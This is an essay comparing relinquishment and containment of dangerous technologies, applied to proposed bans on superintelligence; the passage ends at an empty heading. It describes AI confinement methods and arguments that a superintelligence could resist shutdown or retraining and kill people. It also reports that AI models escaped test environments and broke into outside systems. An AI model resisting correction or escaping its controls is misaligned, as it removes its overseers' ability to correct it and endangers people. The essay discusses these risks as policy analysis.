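# Relinquishment: prohibiting technologies that cannot be contained, and the case of superintelligence

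## What relinquishment means and how it differs from containment

Relinquishment is the decision not to develop a technology, or not to do a kind of research, because of the harm it could cause. Its advocates would apply it to technologies with great catastrophic potential, which is the size of the worst harm an activity could cause, whatever its probability. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, brought the word into the debate with an essay on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in Wired (2000), where he proposed "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". The same idea now underlies proposals to prohibit artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill in the United States Congress to prohibit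 superintelligence.

Societies handle most dangerous things by containment instead. They develop or keep the thing and rely on physical, technical or institutional barriers to prevent harm beyond them. Smallpox virus, for example, still exists in laboratory freezers behind airlocks, air filters and armed guards.

### What each one needs in order to succeed

Containment lets a dangerous technology exist, so safety depends entirely on the barriers around it. They have to hold against accidents and theft for as long as anyone keeps the technology. Its keepers also have to remain willing to maintain them, even when looser rules would make the technology more useful or profitable. If the technology can think, the barriers have to hold against it as well.

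Relinquishment keeps a technology from existing, so there is nothing to guard. But every actor capable of building it has to abstain, and a single one that goes ahead can defeat the purpose. Only a few governments could have built an atomic bomb in 1945. When a technology gets cheaper and the knowledge spreads, more actors have to abstain, even if no one's intentions have changed.

A careful laboratory can contain its own copy of a dangerous technology alone, which can make containment look easier than relinquishment, but containing every copy depends on every laboratory that holds one. Suppose ten laboratories each keep a dangerous organism, and each has a one in a thousand chance per year of letting it out. The chance that none of them does so in fifty years is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance of at least one escape. These figures are invented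 and assume that leaks are independent, but in general the risk grows with each additional keeper and each additional year. The same is true of relinquishment, where the risk is that someone breaks the prohibition, so neither approach is safer by definition.

When containment fails, the technology has escaped, but when relinquishment fails, somebody has the technology and may still be containing it. Unfortunately, whoever has it is probably working in secret, and a profession that has given up a field will have had little practice in containing its products. So even a committed advocate of relinquishment has some reason to want good containment methods available.

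### Policies that resemble relinquishment

Other policies restrict a dangerous technology without giving it up. Regulation lets an activity continue under conditions, such as a license or an inspection, though a license that no applicant could ever obtain amounts to a prohibition. A moratorium is a prohibition meant to end on a set date or when a stated condition is met. While it lasts, it restricts everyone as much as a permanent ban would.

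Non-proliferation limits who may hold a technology, which for the world as a whole is a form of containment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five states as nuclear powers and commits its other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those other parties have relinquished the weapons, but the weapons still exist, and everyone's safety depends on how well the states that own them guard them.

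A ban on use also leaves the technology in existence. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but left states free to make and stockpile them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited the development and production of biological weapons, which makes it a case of relinquishment. Relinquishment also differs from differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first. Someone who favors this approach may still expect the dangerous technology to arrive eventually.

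### Four choices that fix a proposal

A proposal to relinquish a technology must specify how much to give up, at which stage to intervene, how long the restriction lasts and whom it binds. Without these details, it is unclear what anyone must stop doing.

Suppose biologists could design a bacterium that quickly breaks down wood and turns it into fuel. It would be valuable in a factory tank, but it would also copy itself wherever it found wood. If it could live outdoors, it might destroy forests faster than anyone could respond.

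Relinquishment can be broad or narrow. The broadest version would prohibit all genetic engineering of microbes, including the strains that make insulin. A narrower one would prohibit every microbe designed to digest wood. The narrowest would prohibit only those strains that can survive outside a tank, so research could continue on strains that die without a nutrient the factory supplies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls this narrow end of the range fine-grained relinquishment. It requires giving up much less, but an inspector then has to tell a forbidden strain from a permitted one that may differ from it by a few genes.

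The stages run from research (finding out which genes digest wood) through development (assembling a living cell) and deployment (running the bacterium in commercial tanks) to use, such as spraying it on an enemy's forests. The danger from anything that copies itself begins when the first copy exists, in this case the first living cell, because one leak is enough for it to spread. A law that prohibits only deployment is containment, because it lets a laboratory keep that cell in a freezer and relies on it staying there to protect the forests. Relinquishment proper prohibits development. A prohibition on research goes further, since it also aims to prevent anyone from learning how to make the organism.

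The prohibition could be permanent, or last ten years, or last until someone has shown that a virus reliably kills the bacterium. Someone would have to judge whether such a condition had been met, and the choice of judge may matter as much as the wording. A permanent prohibition may not be possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. If so, a prohibition that doesn't effectively stop research can only delay the technology.

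The last choice is whom the prohibition should bind. A company can make a promise, a profession can adopt a code, a legislature can pass a national law, and states can sign a treaty. Spores cross borders, so a national law protects the country's forests only if other countries do the same. Larger groups have a greater need for verification, the means by which parties to a prohibition check that the others comply. Verification would be difficult here because a tank that grows the forbidden bacterium looks much like a tank that brews beer.

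"Ban the wood-eating bacterium" could therefore mean that one company withdraws a product for a decade, or that the world permanently gives up a branch of microbiology. An objection to the worldwide ban may not apply to the company's withdrawal.

### The same choices in proposals about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) required AGI to perform at or above the human level in a wide range of domains, including novel ones. Superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond AGI, but they noted that most accounts describe it informally without defining it exactly.

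Proposed legislation has the same looseness. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people in many different fields or kinds of task, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That includes AGI as usually defined. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), which reported on the bill's unveiling on September 23, gave a different wording, under which a system must exceed human performance "across most domains". The summary's wording would cover a system that only equaled people, but the Common Dreams wording would not. Both versions add a separate test, the capability to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the government.

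Many proposals avoid the problem of defining intelligence by limiting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is easily confused with FLOPS, or operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed. By Sotala and Yampolskiy's figures, the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached about 10^16 FLOPS. At that speed, it would have performed about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a hundred days. A compute limit appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

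Current proposals make the four choices quite differently. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a bill that combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause in advanced AI development. An earlier bill, which Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts safeguards against the dangers of AI. In a draft of that bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), he quoted a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to prohibit superintelligence. A 2023 open letter with more than 1,000 signatories asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

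| Proposal | How much | Stage | How long | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill: ban | Superintelligence | Development and deployment | Permanently | Any person or entity under US law; agreements sought with other countries |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | "Advanced AI" | Development | Until a federal regulator has rules and model reviews in place | Developers under US law |
| Data center bill | New data centers | Construction, before any training | Until Congress enacts AI safeguards | Builders in the United States |
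| Call by Hinton, Bengio and others | Superintelligence | Development | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| Open letter of 2023 | Systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 | Training | At least six months | All key actors, by government moratorium if necessary |

Only the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill is permanent. The call by Hinton, Bengio and others uses the word "prohibition", but it states conditions for lifting the ban, so the proposal is a moratorium, though possibly a very long one. The data center bill applies to the hardware that developers would need, not to AI systems themselves.

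### Where a survey of 2014 placed relinquishment

Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to cover every major response to the risk of AGI causing a global catastrophe. Their survey appeared online in December 2014 and is useful today as a record of what people working on the subject thought then.

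The survey sorts the responses into three groups. Societal proposals act on people and institutions, external constraints restrict an AGI from outside, and internal constraints make it safe through its own design. "Relinquish technology" is one of the societal proposals, along with doing nothing, integrating AGIs into society, regulating research and enhancing human capabilities. It has two branches, "outlaw AGI" and "restrict hardware". Under the first, the survey cites, among others, Weng and colleagues, who considered a ban that would either be permanent or last until society found a way to handle conflicts between human and robot values. Under the second, it cites Berglas, who wanted to halt the production of more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, and Branwen, who argued that chip factories are easy to regulate because they are few, expensive and hard to hide. The survey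 reports that Berglas later stopped believing such restrictions could work.

The survey covers containment as "AGI confinement", a type of external constraint. Confinement methods include asking the system only questions that a human could in principle answer unaided, running it in a simulated world, wiping its memory after each job, and leaving tempting resources within reach to see whether it takes them.

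Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider proposals for relinquishment "viable". They thought relinquishment had the same problems as regulation, but worse, including the need for worldwide cooperation and the advantage a country gains by cheating. They knew of no general, multi-use technology that people had given up for good, and saw no theoretical reason to expect AGI to be the first. They were more favorable to confinement, which they valued "as a first line of defense", above all for a team that produced an AGI unexpectedly and had spent little on security. But they thought it might lull researchers into thinking they had done their duty, and that relying on it alone would be risky. They reported a consensus that external constraints might gain time with less advanced AGIs but would be useless against truly superintelligent ones. A careful team that confines its own system also does nothing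 to stop a careless team elsewhere. For the long run, they placed their hopes in internal constraints, chiefly in AGIs that learn human values.

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave their verdict on relinquishment in one short paragraph, and its historical premise concerns giving up a general technology permanently, which is the broadest and longest form of prohibition. They classed milder prohibitions as regulation. These included review boards with the power to ban research partly or completely, and a treaty, which they credited to Wilson, under which states would regulate or temporarily prohibit research once experts agreed on a "reasonable level of concern". They generally supported regulation because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible scenarios. Anyone who cites their survey against a conditional moratorium on superintelligence is therefore probably citing the verdict on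 relinquishment when the one on regulation applies. Their political forecast is also out of date. They thought regulation of AGI was unlikely in the near future because most academics did not take the threat seriously, but by 2026 prominent AI scientists were themselves asking for a prohibition.

### The four positions

Advocates of full prohibition, from Joy to Sanders and Casar, hold that nobody should build a technology that people cannot reliably control and whose worst outcome would be catastrophic. Advocates of narrow relinquishment follow Ray Kurzweil, whose *Promise and Peril* (2000) answered Joy. They would give up only specific dangerous capabilities or designs while the wider field continues. A third camp would build advanced AI within limits, under safeguards and at a pace that developers agree on. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both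 support slowing down if others do the same. Those who reject relinquishment think it unworkable or harmful. They include the philosopher Max More, whose *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) replied to Joy, and President Trump, who told the United Nations in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams judged from Trump's remarks that he did not know the word's technical meaning.

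## The case for prohibiting what cannot be contained

The best-known argument for relinquishment comes from *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy considered how humanity might survive robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, rejected escape and defense, and concluded that relinquishment was "the only realistic alternative".

### Joy's elimination

Joy's argument started from self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but a robot, an engineered microbe or a nanobot (a robot built at the scale of molecules) could copy itself, and so could its copies. A single escape could therefore harm the whole world. His most extreme example was "gray goo", a scenario from the engineer Eric Drexler in which artificial bacteria outcompete natural ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start it.

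He also expected small groups and even individuals to get hold of these technologies. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. The new technologies would require only knowledge, so he wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Some people had suggested colonizing space before the worst happened. Joy answered that most of humanity would stay behind, and that the colonists might take their problems with them.

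The other option was a shield, and Drexler had proposed one made of nanotechnology that would act as an immune system for the biosphere and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a system from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself. He also quoted Arthur C. Clarke, who suspected that a total defense against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but only with technology that would also produce far worse weapons. Joy thought that defenses against robotics and genetic engineering had similar problems, because they would come too late and developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat.

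Escape would save too few people to be a real alternative, so Joy's conclusion depends on his claim that any shield must be late or dangerous. He argued for that claim mainly in the case of nanotechnology, and mostly by analogy. It is too strong for genetic engineering, because a vaccine is a shield against a virus, and making one is much safer than releasing the virus. His point about timing is stronger, since an engineered virus could cross the world in weeks, while a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and distribute. But he also thought the breakthrough to self-replicating nanotechnology was quite likely within 20 years, and 26 years later nobody has made it, so defenders have had more time than he expected.

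An argument by elimination also has to hold the last option to the standard that ruled out the others, but Joy judged relinquishment more leniently. He admitted that relinquishing robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Nuclear technology divides fairly well into commercial and military uses, and monitors could detect atomic tests and measure radioactivity. The newer technologies do not divide so clearly, and companies, not government laboratories, were developing them. He wrote that verification becomes harder as relinquished work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work.

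Joy proposed a verification system like the one for biological weapons, his model of successful relinquishment, but on an unprecedented scale. The treaty on those weapons, however, has no inspectorate. Under Joy's proposal, inspectors would work in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Companies would give up some secrecy, and everyone would give up some privacy. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle when necessary. Joy called this a difficult problem but "not an unsolvable" one.

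Joy's own premises make relinquishment harder to verify. If knowledge alone is enough to build a weapon, inspectors have to watch everyone who has that knowledge. His argument therefore makes relinquishment the best option only if someone can make it work, which he hoped was possible but gave little evidence for.

### Perrow's test for what to abandon

Joy gave no rule for deciding which technologies are too dangerous. The sociologist Charles Perrow had published one sixteen years earlier in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of high-risk systems prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow asked whether a system has complex interactions, in which small failures combine in ways that neither its designers nor its operators foresee, and whether it is tightly coupled, so that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. A system with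 both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident however well people run it, which is what Perrow meant by a "normal" accident. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

That alone is no reason to give up a system, since its accidents may be small or society may depend on it. Perrow therefore sorted systems into three groups by their catastrophic potential and by the cost of alternatives, meaning what society would have to spend or give up to get the same benefits another way or do without them.

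| Perrow's verdict | Grounds | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | The unavoidable risks outweigh any reasonable benefit | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power |
| Restrict | Society can hardly do without the system, or expects large benefits from it, but should run fewer risks | Marine shipping, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | The system partly corrects itself, and modest efforts would make it safer | Chemical plants, air travel, mining, cars |

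An analyst can apply this test without knowing the exact probability of a disaster, which suits new technologies that have no accident record. But the analyst has to be right about what people will do instead, as well as about the worst accident. Perrow expected a worse nuclear accident than Three Mile Island, and Chernobyl followed two years after his book. He also thought that society could replace nuclear power at a tolerable cost. The replacement has often been coal, whose smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, even counting Chernobyl.

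### The ruin argument

Perrow weighed dangers against benefits. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, and four co-authors argued in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that such weighing makes no sense when the harm is what they called ruin, an irreversible loss such as a gambler's loss of his last dollar or the extinction of a species. A gambler can keep playing after an ordinary loss and may win the money back, but once ruined he cannot play, so he never collects the gains that made the bet look attractive.

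The risk of ruin also accumulates, like the risk of a leak from the ten laboratories imagined earlier. If an activity has the same probability *p* of causing ruin each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of ruin at some point in those *n* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe becomes 63 percent over a century, and a 0.1 percent annual risk becomes 9.5 percent. To keep the risk for the century below 1 percent, the annual risk has to stay below about 1 in 10,000. Ten separate technologies that each carry an annual risk of 0.1 percent have a combined risk of 63 percent over a century. A regulator who assessed each one alone might approve all ten because one chance in a thousand is small, even though together they would make a catastrophe within the century more likely than not.

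If *p* is constant, however small, ruin becomes almost certain when the activity continues for long enough. But *p* may not be constant. If the annual risk starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, the cumulative risk levels off at about 18 percent. The argument is therefore strongest against dangers that people cannot learn to reduce. Evidence that containment is steadily improving is a partial answer to it, although an 18 percent chance of ruin is still a terrible risk.

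Critics object that such reasoning would forbid everything. Crossing the road carries a small risk of death, and a person who crosses it every day accumulates that risk as the formula describes. Critics add that someone can imagine a path from almost any invention to disaster. Taleb and his co-authors replied that their rule applies only to harm that is both irreversible and system-wide. A pedestrian's death is irreversible, but it does not spread to the rest of humanity. They recommended ordinary risk management for harm with a natural limit, including harm from small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from a reactor accident is local. They wanted strict precaution for genetically modified crops, because modified organisms can spread through ecosystems everywhere. Perrow had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that nuclear power should be abandoned and DNA research only restricted.

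Limiting the rule in this way answers the charge that it forbids everything, but the dispute then becomes which harms qualify. Many biologists reject the idea that a modified crop could ruin the planet. If they are right, *p* is zero, and so is the result of the formula. The rule is also unclear when developing a technology and abstaining from it both carry a risk of ruin. A technology that might cause human extinction might also prevent it, for instance by stopping a pandemic, in which case *p* is above zero for abstaining too.

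### From ruin to superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do not think *p* is small. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue in four steps that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

They begin by arguing that superintelligence is within reach. They see no reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level, since a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its cells signal far more slowly than transistors switch. Recent results in mathematics give this step some support. Forty-two fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, signed a letter on September 16, 2026, saying that the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic now work at the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject (Times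 Higher Education, *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

The main objection to this step is that mathematical ability may not carry over to other fields. A developer can train a system on huge numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check, whereas a biology experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. The Royal Society signatories thought it "highly likely" that the systems were comparably strong in fields such as cybersecurity and biological agents, but they were inferring this from their own field. Wang works for a company competing to build the technology. Still, the objection is more about when superintelligence will arrive than whether anyone can build it.

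The argument's next step is that developers cannot reliably set such a system's goals. Engineers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to tell what goals they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI models as grown, not crafted. They compare training with human evolution. Our ancestors survived by seeking out energy-rich food, yet their descendants drink diet soda, which tastes sweet and contains almost no energy. In the same way, a system could do well in training and acquire goals that nobody intended. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the goals specified in training to stop governing a system once it can rewrite itself. Such a system could kill people without hating them, because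 most goals are easier to reach with more energy and materials, and without people who might switch the system off.

Critics reply that developers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can test a model, find its faults and retrain it, and today's models mostly do what their users ask. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone builds one in. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* reports that he attributes recent incidents, in which AI models escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems, to engineering failures rather than existential risk. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behavior in a system too weak to get its own way is little evidence of how a system strong enough to do so would behave. Today's evidence cannot settle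 the dispute, because the decisive test would require building such a system.

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting early versions fail and fixing them. They could not do this with a superintelligence whose goals turned out wrong, because it could prevent anyone from shutting it down or retraining it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with a space probe, which nobody can reach for repairs after launch. Several probes have been destroyed by small errors that an engineer could have fixed in minutes on the ground.

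This step seems to require a sudden jump in ability, but many researchers expect ability to rise gradually. In that case, developers would see smaller failures first, learn from them, and use each generation of systems to help supervise the next. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that even a gradual rise includes a first system that could overpower its developers. Until that system exists, nobody can check whether the lessons from weaker systems apply to it. Much of the disagreement about their argument concerns how far those lessons carry over.

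Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt general AI progress long before superintelligence exists, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people can no longer stop it. They picture AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings the companies more money than the one below, but an unmarked rung sets off an explosion that kills everyone. The companies cannot plan to stop just below a rung they cannot see. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to hold more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

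The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would have stopped the field at any earlier stage. The open letter of 2023 asked for a pause at the level of GPT-4. Developers have gone far beyond it, and humanity has survived. Such a record can be evidence for those who doubt the danger and still be no reason to feel safer about the next advance. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives even odds that one of the next ten advances is fatal, and has no idea which. Each advance then has a 5 percent chance of being the fatal one. After five safe advances, this person's confidence that none of the ten is fatal should rise from 50 percent to about 67 percent. But the risk from the sixth rises to 6.7 percent, because the remaining danger is spread over fewer advances.

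Others accept that the threshold is unknown but would prepare to slow AI development instead of halting it now. Shivam reported in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The employees' main worry was AI that improves itself faster than people can understand or control it. The plan works only if somebody notices the danger in time and the tools are ready by then. The Royal Society signatories doubted that the public would get enough warning, and wrote that once the situation is obvious "it may be too late to act".

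### How certain the argument has to be

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the argument rests on theory and on analogies with evolution, space probes and weaker AI systems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used this argument to stress-test their method of checking whether decision-makers understand the safety arguments they rely on. They noted that when uncertainty is low, direct measurements of a system can give an argument a factual basis. When uncertainty is extreme, only structural and theoretical arguments may be available, and those need a factual basis too. Such arguments can justify serious worry, but hardly the certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's title.

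A ban can be justified without that certainty. International Business Times reported that Hinton told the BBC a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Spread evenly, 10 percent in a decade is about 1 percent a year, the rate that makes ruin probable within a century. Someone who believes Hinton's figure and accepts the ruin argument has a case for prohibition, even if Yudkowsky and Soares are much too pessimistic.

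Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, compared the decision with the first atomic test in 1945. Some of the physicists feared the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, so they calculated the risk before going ahead. Joy gave their revised figure as three in a million. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Browne pointed out that leading AI scientists can offer no such reassurance and say there is "no technical means in sight" for controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. He also noted that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, while a superintelligence could do all three. Joy had made much the same contrast between a bomb and a robot.

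The lack of a reassuring calculation matters because of the burden of proof, though it does not show that the risk is high. Taleb and his co-authors placed that burden on those who want to do something that might cause ruin, and Browne's comparison depends on placing it there too. A skeptic who thinks extinction by AI is just a story will want evidence that AI could cause ruin before accepting that burden.

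### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists widely agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports the decision. The statement's preamble refers to AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed every human on two-thirds of cognitive tasks would count as superintelligence under the press release's wording but not under the preamble's.

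The scientists who signed include Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The other signatories have little in common politically. They include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; former Irish president Mary Robinson; and Prince Harry and Meghan. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* described the inclusion of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's political movement. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter soon after the launch, and the latest figure on its list of open letters, from 2026, is 134,015.

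The many signatures show broad support for the idea, but the signatories do not all mean the same thing by it. Russell denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. That reading is much narrower than the general halt Yudkowsky and Soares want. But if they are right that the threshold is invisible, nobody can say which actions have a substantial chance of crossing it, so the narrower reading offers little protection.

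The two conditions also rest on different arguments. The condition about scientific consensus concerns the danger and allows that scientists may one day solve the problem of control. The condition about public support could keep the prohibition in force even if they did. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, defended the second condition by saying that the companies had never asked humanity "if this is OK".

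The institute supported this point with a national poll, in which 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is a clear majority, but the institute campaigns for this policy. Its chair, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development, but the other 95 percent would include people with no opinion and people who want superintelligence developed under regulation.

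Several signatories also addressed what Perrow called the cost of alternatives. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and Aguirre argued that the companies could build powerful tools for science and medicine without racing toward machines that replace people. If they are right, superintelligence belongs among the systems Perrow would abandon. If certain diseases can be cured only with superintelligence, people would lose much more by giving it up.

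The institute's allies repeated the demand almost word for word in the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, and added a ban on AI systems designed to replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, according to the text in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. In September, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked all countries to require licensing before development and before release, make executives criminally liable, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, self-improvement in particular. These measures are closer to strict regulation combined with narrow relinquishment than to a prohibition of superintelligence as such.

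### ControlAI's case

ControlAI, a nonprofit that has drafted bills for British and American legislators, rejects anything less than prohibition. Its founder, Miotti, responded in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had called for slower development. He argued that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", because the companies would still build a system that nobody can control. Since a superintelligence built in one country would endanger all the others, the prohibition has to be worldwide.

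Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, to ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else builds it. They would begin with bilateral agreements, deter anyone who might break them, and use the West's control over advanced chips to verify compliance. Other AI development, including for defense, would continue. With China, he would seek agreements backed by "credible deterrence". Browne put more weight on shared interest. He thought all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because a system no one can control would strip every state of its sovereignty.

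Part of this case depends on Miotti's definition of superintelligence as swarms of autonomous AI systems that are powerful enough to outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". Few people would want to build that, but the companies say they want a superintelligence they can control. Their disagreement with Miotti is about whether that is possible.

Miotti's claim that slowing down only postpones the disaster has the same weakness. It is right if nobody can ever control a superintelligence. But if researchers need twenty years rather than five to learn how to control one, the extra fifteen years could prevent the disaster.

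## The case for giving up only the most dangerous part

Ray Kurzweil agreed with Joy about most of the danger. In his reply, he wrote that he had helped bring the risks of self-replicating technology to Joy's attention, and that he often defended Joy against critics who thought such machines impossible. He also agreed that people should relinquish some technology, but he disagreed with Joy about what he called "granularity", meaning how finely to divide technology before deciding which parts to give up.

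### Kurzweil's three levels

Relinquishment could cover all technology, whole fields or specific capabilities. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to abolish all modern technology. Kurzweil thought this was neither desirable nor feasible. He wrote that a couple of centuries ago almost everyone led a short, poor life that a single misfortune could ruin, and that many people still do.

Kurzweil took Joy to be proposing that we relinquish whole fields, such as nanotechnology, although Joy's phrase "the technologies that are too dangerous" could also mean something narrower. Kurzweil's main objection was that benefits and dangers are entangled. A laboratory that can engineer a treatment for cancer can also engineer a pathogen, so a ban on the field would take the treatment away from millions of patients. In support, he cited a passage from Kaczynski, who had argued that technology is a unified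 system and that nobody can keep the good parts without the bad. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski about the entanglement but not that the bad outweighs the good.

Kurzweil also argued that a field such as nanotechnology results from a trend toward smaller parts throughout industry and from "myriad projects with diverse goals", so a government could not shut it down like a single project. A ban would affect companies that make computer chips, drugs and sunscreen, almost none of which want to build anything that copies itself. He expected a ban to drive the work underground.

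Kurzweil's entanglement argument creates a difficulty for his own position. If nobody can separate the good from the bad in a whole field, it is unclear why anyone could do so for a single capability. The mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1955 that it was "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). Kurzweil therefore needs the entanglement to be partial, so that useful work can do without some dangerous capabilities. Whether that is possible depends on the technology. He took his examples from nanotechnology, where the separation looks unusually easy.

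### A rule for replicators

The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler founded, published guidelines for nanotechnology in June 2000. Their main rule on self-replication was that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Joy had joined a discussion of the draft in May and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, so in practice his position was close to that of the advocates of narrow relinquishment.

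The rule allows a replicator that needs an artificial fuel or "vitamin" found nowhere in nature. It would also allow the strain of wood-eating bacterium that dies without a nutrient from the factory. The guidelines also recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it completely. A replicator with a scrambled blueprint cannot build anything and so cannot evolve into something worse.

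Manufacturers would lose very little by obeying, because a factory has no use for machines that can live outdoors. The loss looked even smaller in 2004, when Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines. Nanoscale tools fixed in place could make the products, much as robots do on an assembly line. The Foresight Institute then tightened its guidelines to avoid any self-replicating system except in approved and controlled circumstances. It compared a tool removed from such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket, since neither works on its own.

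None of this has had a real test, because compliance is voluntary, companies score themselves, and nobody has yet built a molecular replicator. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, conceded that a determined group of terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, build one that spreads in the wild. The institute had declined to endorse a treaty on nanotechnology, partly because a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. The same objection applies to the institute's own rule, since a single replicator that spreads in the wild could cause a disaster.

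A narrow rule has an advantage over a ban on all nanotechnology when somebody cheats. Law-abiding researchers would still be working in the field, so they would be better able to recognize a rogue replicator and build defenses against it.

### The broadcast architecture

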